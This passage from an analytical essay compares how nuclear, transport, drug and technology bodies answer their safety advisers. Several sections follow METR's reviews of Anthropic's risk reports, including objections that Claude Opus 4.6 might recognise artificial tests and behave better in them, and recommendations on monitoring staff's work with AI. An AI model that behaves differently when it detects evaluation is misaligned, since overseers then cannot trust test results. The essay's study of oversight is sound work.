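The public learns much less, because operators don't have to publish their reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often a committee's objections succeed. The operator also chooses the committee's members, most of whom can be its own employees, although the regulator can object to them. Condition 13 makes it hard for the operator to hide advice, but it does little to stop a committee that wants to avoid a confrontation from withholding its advice or softening it until there is nothing to reject.

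### The board that US energy secretaries must answer

The US Department of Energy runs the plants that make and dismantle the country's nuclear weapons, and for decades it largely policed safety at those plants itself. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee their safety. The president appoints up to five members, subject to Senate confirmation. The board cannot order the department to do anything.

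It can, however, issue a formal recommendation, which starts a fixed procedure:

1. The board publishes the recommendation, and the energy secretary accepts or rejects it in writing, in whole or in part.
2. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board either reaffirms its advice or revises it.
3. The secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports to the committees of Congress that oversee the department.
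4. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying out the recommendation. It must tell Congress if the work will take more than a year.

An energy secretary who rejects the board's advice under this procedure must argue the matter a second time, in front of Congress. Secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, at least in part.

Acceptance has not always led to prompt action. In May 1994 the board urged the department to deal with plutonium and other dangerous materials left in unsafe conditions when weapons production stopped. The board wanted the most urgent work done within two to three years. The secretary accepted, and the department drew up a plan but fell far behind, so in January 2000 the board issued a new recommendation on the same subject. An agreement rate would count the 1994 recommendation as a success once the secretary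 accepted it, even though some of the material had still not been dealt with almost six years later.

The duty also covers only formal recommendations. The board issued none between the end of 2015 and early 2019, and raised its concerns in letters and staff reports instead. Letters can be quicker and less confrontational, but they don't oblige a secretary to publicly accept or reject anything.

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations from the board, kept the board away from facilities that the department considered less hazardous, and excluded workers at the sites from the definition of the public. The department said it wanted to clarify roles and responsibilities. The board held public hearings and objected that the order conflicted with the law. In December 2019 Congress sided with the board, strengthening its right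 to information and making clear that its remit included workers. The department revised the order in 2020.

The dispute shows a weakness in any duty to reply. Officials who must answer advice in public have a reason to withhold information that could support it, and the duty itself does not prevent this. The board regained its access after about a year and a half, because Congress changed the law.

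A president can also weaken the duty without issuing an order, by leaving board seats empty. In 2025, departures left the board with fewer than the three members it needs for a quorum. Without a quorum, the board cannot vote for a new recommendation, so the secretary has nothing new to answer.

### Accident investigators and their acceptance rate

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates US transport accidents but cannot write safety rules. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, the secretary must by law respond in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether he or she intends to adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, and give a timetable for adoption or detailed reasons for refusal. The board publishes both the recommendation and the response. It also asks airlines, manufacturers and state governments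 to reply to its recommendations, but this law does not require them to.

The board has long reported that recipients act acceptably on more than 80% of its recommendations. This is a better sign of influence than an ordinary agreement rate, because each recommendation asks somebody to change something. But the rate covers only recommendations on which the board has closed its file with a verdict:

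acceptance rate = *a* / (*a* + *u*)

Here *a* is the number of recommendations the board closed as acceptable and *u* is the number it closed as unacceptable. Suppose the board has issued 100 recommendations and has closed 60 as acceptable and 15 as unacceptable, with 25 still open. The acceptance rate is 60/75, or 80%, although recipients have done what the board wanted in only 60 of the 100 cases. A recommendation that a recipient neither carries out nor clearly refuses can stay out of the calculation for years. If the board eventually closes it as acceptable, it counts the same as one that the recipient adopted in a month.

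In February 1988, chemicals in the hold of an American Airlines jet started a fire, but the aircraft landed safely in Nashville. The hold, a type called class D, had no smoke detector or extinguisher. Its designers had relied on sealing it so tightly that a fire would run out of oxygen. The board asked the FAA to require detectors and extinguishing systems in all class D holds. The FAA declined, mainly because it judged that the cost would outweigh the benefit.

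On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 took off from Miami with chemical oxygen generators in a class D hold. The generators gave off oxygen as they burned, so sealing the hold could not starve the fire. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the FAA's failure to require fire detection and suppression systems in such holds among the contributing causes. The FAA issued a rule requiring them in 1998.

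The FAA had met its duty to reply, and its reason for refusing was serious, since regulators have to weigh costs against rare accidents. After the crash, the written refusal made it easy to show who had considered the danger and rejected the remedy, which probably helped get the rule adopted quickly. Before the crash, nobody who read the refusal both disagreed with it and could overrule it. Under condition 13, by contrast, the reply goes to a regulator with powers of its own.

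### Whether AI developers must answer

No AI developer is publicly known to be required to respond publicly to its safety advisers about its models. The Safety and Security Committee may leave Transluce's concerns unanswered, and OpenAI's three oversight bodies are not known to have replied to the dismissed researchers' letter. Anthropic's safety policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, but no known provision requires the company to publish an answer to each objection. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have no publicly known independent body to answer. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates, but only to the employee who filed a report.

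Meta has come closest to requiring itself to answer independent advice, though on content moderation rather than AI safety. It has committed to respond publicly within 60 days to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations. It can reject these, but it must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. In December 2022 the board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians and celebrities extra review before Meta removed them. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them in whole or in part and explained its position on the rest. Meta could make the same commitment for advice on its AI models, but it has no independent body to give that advice.

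Charnock and colleagues propose regular reports that list the recommendations a developer has not acted on, which would let outsiders see when advice goes unanswered. For now, outsiders depend on reviewers to record what a company did about the reviewers' objections. METR has done this in most detail at Anthropic.

### What METR's objections changed in early 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model might take on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes what followed in unusual detail. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25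 February. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the reasoning. Its two main objections were that Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them than it otherwise would, and that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

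After the revision, METR dropped eight objections, two of which it had classed as significant and six as minor. Six significant and nine minor ones remained. If METR added none between the two versions, Anthropic's changes resolved 8 of 23 objections (about 35%), but only a quarter of the significant ones.

METR was more critical in its next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR again agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based that view largely on other evidence and judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

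Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have chosen the same answer. Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that following up only with people who had given worrying answers could bias the result.

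One of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR said Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and dropped the objection from an updated review, which it sent to the company on 27 April, the same day as the original. The updated review therefore can't be used to confirm that Anthropic made the correction.

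The table gives the main objections from both reviews.

| METR's objection | Outcome in METR's updated review |
|---|---|
| Sabotage report: the argument assumed that dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also produce them | Dropped after Anthropic's revision |
| Sabotage report: it did not set out, in claims that could be tested, which abilities a model would need for sabotage | Dropped after Anthropic's revision |
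| Sabotage report: the model may recognise tests, which weakens the evidence that it has no dangerous goals | Remained |
| Sabotage report: the case should depend on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards | Remained |
| R&D section: Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Dropped because METR expected a correction |
| R&D section: the survey cannot distinguish a very small chance from one just under 50% | Remained |
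| R&D section: AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Remained |

Anthropic mostly changed its text where a better explanation or a correction was enough to meet an objection. The objections that remained generally called for new experiments, better surveys or a different argument, which take longer. It is reasonable to fix a report in that order, but it meant that the objections that were easiest to meet were the most likely to lead to changes.

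METR could confirm changes only to a document. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before METR finished its work, so no objection could have altered the release. By 27 April Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February risk report nor METR's review of it covered. Some of METR's recommendations concerned the company's practice, such as monitoring close to 100% of the work its staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of 10%. No known rule required Anthropic to accept that suggestion or explain why it didn't.

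Anthropic answered many of METR's questions in private, and some of those answers changed METR's mind. METR had worried about how well Anthropic had checked whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic explained that its automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor. Readers could learn about this exchange only from METR, not from Anthropic's report.

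Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews but did not, although METR reworded one passage in the first to reveal less about how the model had changed from its predecessor. METR published two versions of each review and, as it explained in the case of the sabotage report, recommended that readers use the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it. Measuring an adviser's influence requires this kind of comparison between drafts. The later version of the sabotage review also lists every objection METR dropped. Without that list or the earlier version, the eight objections Anthropic met would have disappeared from the record, and METR would have seemed less influential than it was.

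### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

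The other part concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One threshold in the company's safety policy depends on how fast its models improve. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in a single year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress if it continues. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough if the models did not also improve twice as fast.

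Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

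METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that pace, one year brings about eleven days less than two years of ordinary progress. "Less than two" was accurate, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

METR published its criticism on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). However,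 Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

METR's criticism was therefore mainly about how Anthropic had described an uncertain result. Readers of the August report had to wait almost three months for that criticism. That is a long time if the pace of progress has doubled, because models would then improve as much in three months as they once did in six.

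### Evidence that METR could not publish

On the same day, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

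Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes mainly from a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic had underestimated its own earlier progress. METR attributed roughly 80% of the recent acceleration to AI, but called this a guess. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation.

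The benchmark figures alone leave considerable doubt about METR's conclusion, which also rested on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR could not report, for example, the company's forecasts for its future models. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is plausible and also relevant to safety, since faster competitors would add to the danger that METR was studying. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

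METR could at least say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which parts of the argument they are taking on trust. But a company that disagreed with METR could withhold the evidence that would resolve the disagreement.

Anthropic gave the Associated Press no immediate comment on the day of publication. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, replied in a post on X, according to Brinsa. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially sensitive. The reply was substantive and came within days, but it was voluntary, and McCandlish could choose which points to address.

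### Anthropic's change of position on the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its position changed over successive filings with the US securities regulator.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: AI has made its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic: it may not recognise a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
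| 2 November | Anthropic: this has already happened in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold but has not judged any current model to exceed it |
| 5 November | METR: progress has roughly doubled, and Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold by July |
| 9 November | Anthropic: its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 does not appear to meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic: it has met the threshold, judging by its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

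Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing did not identify the future models Anthropic had in mind, or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expected.

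Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to meeting the threshold by recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and models, and testing more systematically whether its models behave as intended. In November it said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

The order of events in the table does not prove that Anthropic gave way to METR, even though its decision came five days after METR published its findings. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It had its own data, which METR had also used, so both could have reached similar conclusions separately. The company was also about to sell shares, and US law makes it liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so its lawyers had a reason to revise the wording whatever METR thought. Anthropic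 also based its decision on what it expected from future models, whereas METR's public case was mostly about progress already made.

The earlier filing does not rule out METR's influence either. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, and the company must have read the assessment before publication to redact it. Its managers may therefore have known METR's conclusions when they wrote the filing of 2 November. Eleven weeks of questions from outsiders could also have led Anthropic's researchers to look at the data differently. Anthropic also faced some pressure after publication. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

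Anthropic could clear up much of this by replying publicly to METR's review and stating which findings it accepted, which it rejected and whether any affected its decision of 10 November. The US energy secretary would have had 45 days to write a similar reply. Anthropic had no deadline, because no known rule required it to reply.

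## Public votes, published letters and resignations

The public knows what METR objected to at Anthropic because Anthropic let METR publish its reviews. Most advice to AI developers stays private, and a manager who rejects private advice has to answer only to the adviser. Once an objection is public, an insurer can refuse cover, a hospital can decline to buy the product, a legislator can demand an explanation, and a lawyer can quote the warning after an accident. Publicity does little where nobody else has the power to act, and an organisation can avoid it altogether by not asking for advice.

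### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, later named after Enrico Fermi. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted nuclear power as well as licensing it, consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), the committee reported internally that it had too little information to say the reactor could run on that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the company could fill the gaps before the reactor was due to start operating, and recommended more experiments with reactors of this type.

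The commission kept the report to itself. One of its members, Thomas Murray, told the joint committee of Congress that oversaw atomic energy about the advisers' conclusions. The joint committee demanded the report but refused the commission's condition that Congress treat it as confidential. The governor of Michigan also asked for the report and did not get it. On 2 August 1956 the commission voted 3–1 to grant a construction permit, with Murray against.

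The secret advice had some effect. The company agreed to run tests, and the commission made the permit conditional on the company settling the open safety questions before it operated the reactor. But people living near the site could not judge whether that was enough. Labour unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove the advisers right, since they had complained about missing evidence and not predicted that fault.

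In 1957, before the courts acted, Congress wrote the committee into law and ordered it to review every application for a commercial reactor. The law also required the committee's reports to be public, except for classified material. The commission could no longer choose whether to consult the committee about a new reactor or whether to release its unclassified advice.

### What the published letters changed

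The committee has up to 15 part-time experts and now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975. NRC staff start by drafting their own safety evaluation of a proposed reactor. The committee discusses the draft, mostly in meetings that are at least partly open to the public, and publishes a letter. If the letter recommends changes, the staff publish a response explaining what they will change or why they won't. The commissioners settle any dispute that remains.

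Some letters led applicants to change their designs. In 1959 the committee wrote that a planned reactor at Piqua, Ohio, would pose an undue danger to the public without a stronger containment, and the applicant agreed to provide one. In 2020 the committee judged that NuScale's small reactor could operate safely, but listed several possible problems it wanted to re-examine. When NuScale later sought approval for a more powerful version, the committee found that the company had changed the design to address those problems.

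In fiscal year 2023 the committee reported that the NRC had carried out, or would carry out, about 85% of that year's recommendations in full and the rest in part. A committee can achieve a high rate by recommending only small changes. Bowen and colleagues found that the NRC had approved six sites for new reactors since 2000 through early site permits, and that the committee had asked for action in only one case, where it wanted the staff to say more about the risk of explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi. The committee may have been lenient in the other five, or the staff may have done careful work because they knew that a public review was coming.

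Edward Teller, the physicist who led an earlier version of the committee, called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". The nuclear industry's trade association still describes the committee's reviews as lengthy and often redundant. Bowen and colleagues estimate that the reviews took up 3% to 11% of the time needed to license a new reactor.

### The committee after May 2025

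On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which cut the personnel and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations" (Federal Register, 2025). The order also directed the committee to focus its permit and licence reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had recently added members and expertise to deal with new reactor designs and would now have to shed some of them.

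The committee must still review applications to build or operate a commercial reactor and publish its findings, because the law requires it and a president cannot repeal a law by executive order. Work required only by the NRC's own rules had no such protection. Those rules require the committee to review every application to extend a reactor's licence, and by July 2025 it had reviewed all 89 extensions the NRC had approved. The NRC then exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from this review, citing the executive order.

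In March 2026 the agency planned to go further with a rule rescinding some of the committee's functions. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* scheduled the rule for publication on 30 June. The committee still met in July. It now does only what the law requires and whatever else the commissioners direct, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, an automated summary of the official notice for that meeting. The commissioners have therefore regained part of the choice that Congress took from their predecessors in 1957.

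Bowen and colleagues, one of whom used to chair the NRC, agree that the committee need not review every copy of an approved design, but they want the committee, not the commissioners, to decide what to skip. The commissioners have narrower technical expertise and would probably listen to staff who might prefer that nobody examined their work. They also have reason to worry about their jobs, since the Trump administration dismissed one commissioner without cause in 2025.

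### How often the FDA follows its drug committees

The best figures on public advice come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine. Its advisory committees, made up mainly of outside doctors and scientists, meet in public and usually vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their advice.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 meetings at which FDA advisers voted between 2008 and 2015, and found that the agency went against their advice in 22% of cases. Of these disagreements, Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 and more lenient in 21. In 48 of the 62 stricter decisions, it held back a new product that the committee had favoured, though it later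 approved 29 of those products.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. It compares the majority vote at each meeting with what the FDA had done one year later and by 30 November 2022. The table gives the results for new drugs. The last column leaves out eight early votes that the committees later replaced.

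| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted for the drug and the FDA approved it | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee voted against the drug and the FDA had not approved it | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| FDA stricter than the committee | 22 cases | 5 cases |
| FDA more lenient than the committee | 8 cases | 20 cases |

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter than its advisers, in large part because the researchers checked the FDA's decisions at different times. After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 22 of the 30 disagreements in the table (73%), close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. The FDA later approved most of the drugs it had held back and some that the committees had opposed.

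By November 2022 the FDA's decisions on new drugs matched 88% of the votes. The FDA nearly always followed favourable votes, but a third of unfavourable votes still ended in approval. Those approvals usually took much longer, with a median wait of 700 days after the vote, compared with 74 days after a favourable one. Companies may have used that time to produce better evidence, so a late approval did not necessarily overrule the committee.

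When the FDA agrees with its advisory committees, they have not necessarily influenced it. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may often persuade the agency, but that they may also only predict its decisions, or meet on terms the agency has arranged to favour the outcome it wants.

The FDA was slower to follow its advisers when a product was already on sale. Zhang and colleagues' sample included 27 meetings about safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawal from the market. After 12 of them, the FDA did less within a year than the committee had advised. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time, found that the FDA had followed 23 of 26 votes on such measures. Delay matters more in these cases because patients are taking the drug in the meantime.

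Zhang and colleagues also found no association between media coverage and disagreement. This is some evidence against the idea that objections are more effective when they get more publicity. But FDA committees normally meet in public, so the study could only compare different levels of coverage of public advice, not public advice with secret advice.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019 the company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show a small benefit at a high dose, while the other did not. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on neurological drugs whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain, and nobody voted yes.

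The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something measurable that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In this case, the change was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had rejected a different case for the drug. It had not voted on this one, and an FDA official had told the meeting that the agency was not relying on it. The FDA did not consult the committee again before approving the drug.

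Three committee members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. In his letter, Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study, so readers may want to treat its interpretations with some care, though its counts come from public records.

The approval stood, but few patients took the drug, which Biogen first priced at $56,000 a year. Large hospitals, including the Cleveland Clinic, declined to give it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. Biogen had already halved the price, and it abandoned the drug in January 2024.

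Hospitals and insurers could read the evidence presented to the committee, watch the debate and cite the vote. Some might have refused the drug anyway because it was expensive and had serious side effects. But the public vote gave doctors who declined to prescribe it, despite its approval, the support of a panel of specialists. The resignations kept the story in the news, but the members who left gave up their votes on later drugs.

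The FDA consulted the committee before fully approving the next two drugs of this kind, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, and the committee voted unanimously for both. The dispute over aducanumab may have encouraged the FDA to ask. The agency overruled its advisers in this way about once a year between 2010 and 2021, Daval told a conference covered by AJMC.

### Fewer meetings

The FDA continued to follow most of the advice it received, but it asked for advice less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The decline began well before the aducanumab vote, so the dispute over that drug cannot have started it.

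The FDA held 29 public advisory meetings across all its products in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In September 2025 the head of its drug centre, George Tidmarsh, spoke of ending committee reviews of individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* and other outlets. No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when meetings on two cancer drugs were expected (BioSpace, 2026, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*).

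The FDA also disagreed with its advisers more often in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven drug meetings that year and found that the FDA went against three of the votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two drugs that the committees had opposed and rejected one that they had supported. Seven meetings are too few to establish a trend.

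Officials say the meetings are slow and expensive and that some members have conflicts of interest. The drug developer Sydnexis told Lawrence it had spent millions of dollars preparing for a meeting, but the FDA decided none was needed and later rejected its drug. Even so, several companies have publicly asked for meetings. When the FDA disagreed with UniQure over a treatment for Huntington's disease, the administration arranged a press call in which a senior official criticised the treatment anonymously. At a committee meeting, officials would have had to make their case in public, and UniQure could have answered.

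In July 2026, the FDA's committee on gene therapies met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The same month, another FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, a class of drugs popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel did so despite a lack of substantive evidence that the four were safe or useful. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the panel met, according to another issue of *This Week at FDA*.

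Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a job career staff used to do. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search to fill vacancies on its committees. If political appointees choose members who already agree with them, a public vote could help persuade people to accept a weak decision.

### Resignations at NASA and Axon

An adviser whose public objections have failed can still resign. Resigning usually attracts attention once, but afterwards the organisation no longer has to listen to the adviser.

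Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. The panel could examine NASA's plans and report on them but could not stop a flight. In April 2002 its departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he was more worried about space shuttle safety than ever before. He was mainly concerned that NASA was putting off improvements for lack of money. NASA had replaced five of the panel's nine members, some of whom thought the agency wanted to silence them. NASA said it wanted people with newer skills.

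The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had damaged the wing at launch, a danger Blomberg's warning had not singled out. The official investigation criticised both NASA and its safety advisory panel, and all nine panel members resigned in September 2003.

The panel members' resignations came too late to affect Columbia, but they allowed NASA to appoint a new panel under a revised charter, with regular meetings and reports. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA. The investigation had already created strong pressure for reform, so the resignations may have added little. NASA lost the members' experience while it was preparing the shuttle to fly again, but it could not leave their seats empty because the law required it to have a panel.

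Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI and other policing technology, though no law required it to. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed not to do so. Early in 2022 the company asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8–4 against it.

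On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones for use in schools. Axon's AI ethics board had never reviewed the plan, and members had urged the company not to announce it. Smith paused the project on 5 June, and the next day nine of the board's 12 members announced their resignations.

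The pause was a success for the objectors, though Smith may have been giving way to intense public criticism. Outsiders cannot confirm that the members had as much influence by resigning as they had in 2019, when they stayed and Axon accepted their advice on face recognition. Axon later created a new advisory council, and Smith continued to argue for armed drones. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list. The board that had persuaded Axon to hold back was no longer there to object internally, but its former chair, Barry Friedman, criticised the test publicly.

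A credible threat to resign can be more useful than a resignation because the adviser can repeat it. The threat works best if the organisation needs the adviser's reputation or is legally required to find a replacement. A single member of a large panel has neither advantage, and may have more influence by staying and publishing a dissent.

### OpenAI's adult-content plan

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight specialists in fields such as psychology and psychiatry, to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's mental health. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. The same day, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for adults who had verified their age.

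The Wall Street Journal later reported that the council's members had unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January 2026. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age checks. OpenAI postponed the feature, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

The council's objection succeeded by the definition used here, because OpenAI delayed the product after hearing it. The council's contribution to the delay is less clear, since staff and investors reportedly had doubts too, the software for estimating users' ages made mistakes, and OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time. The company said it wanted more research on the long-term effects of sexual conversations with chatbots. That is close to the council's concern, but OpenAI could have reached the same view without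 the council's advice.

The public learned of the objection through a leak. OpenAI had no duty to publish what the council said, and the council is not known to have published a letter of its own. A leak can put as much pressure on a company as a formal report, but someone must be willing to risk their position to make it. It may also include only the most quotable remarks and omit the reasoning outsiders need to judge the advice.

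### Does publicity make advisers cautious and companies secretive?

The Atomic Energy Commission argued in 1957 that its advisers would be less candid if their reports were public. The congressional staff who studied the Fermi case replied that experts were unlikely to change the substance of their findings just because others would read them. Hubert Yount, an insurance executive, worried that the prospect of public controversy would put people off joining the advisory committee.

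Later evidence gives the objection some support. In 1993 the officials who set US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve would publish transcripts of their meetings after a five-year delay. A 2018 study by the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after they learned this. Less experienced members became more inclined to conform once they knew that outsiders would read their words, but they also prepared more thoroughly. The economists concluded that the better preparation probably mattered more.

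Voting simultaneously can reduce the pressure on committee members to conform. The consulting firm McKinsey suggested that open roll-call votes at the FDA may have led members to follow influential colleagues who voted first. In 2008 the FDA recommended that members vote at the same time and explain their votes afterwards. The public still learns how each member voted, but members can't wait to see how others vote. Committees can also discuss early ideas in private and publish only their conclusions and dissents.

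The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose a company can choose whether to consult a public panel. Let *q* be the chance that the panel objects, *e* the value to the company of a public endorsement, and *k* the cost of a public objection. Consulting the panel is worthwhile for the company only if (1 − *q*)*e* is greater than *qk*, which means

*q* < *e* / (*e* + *k*)

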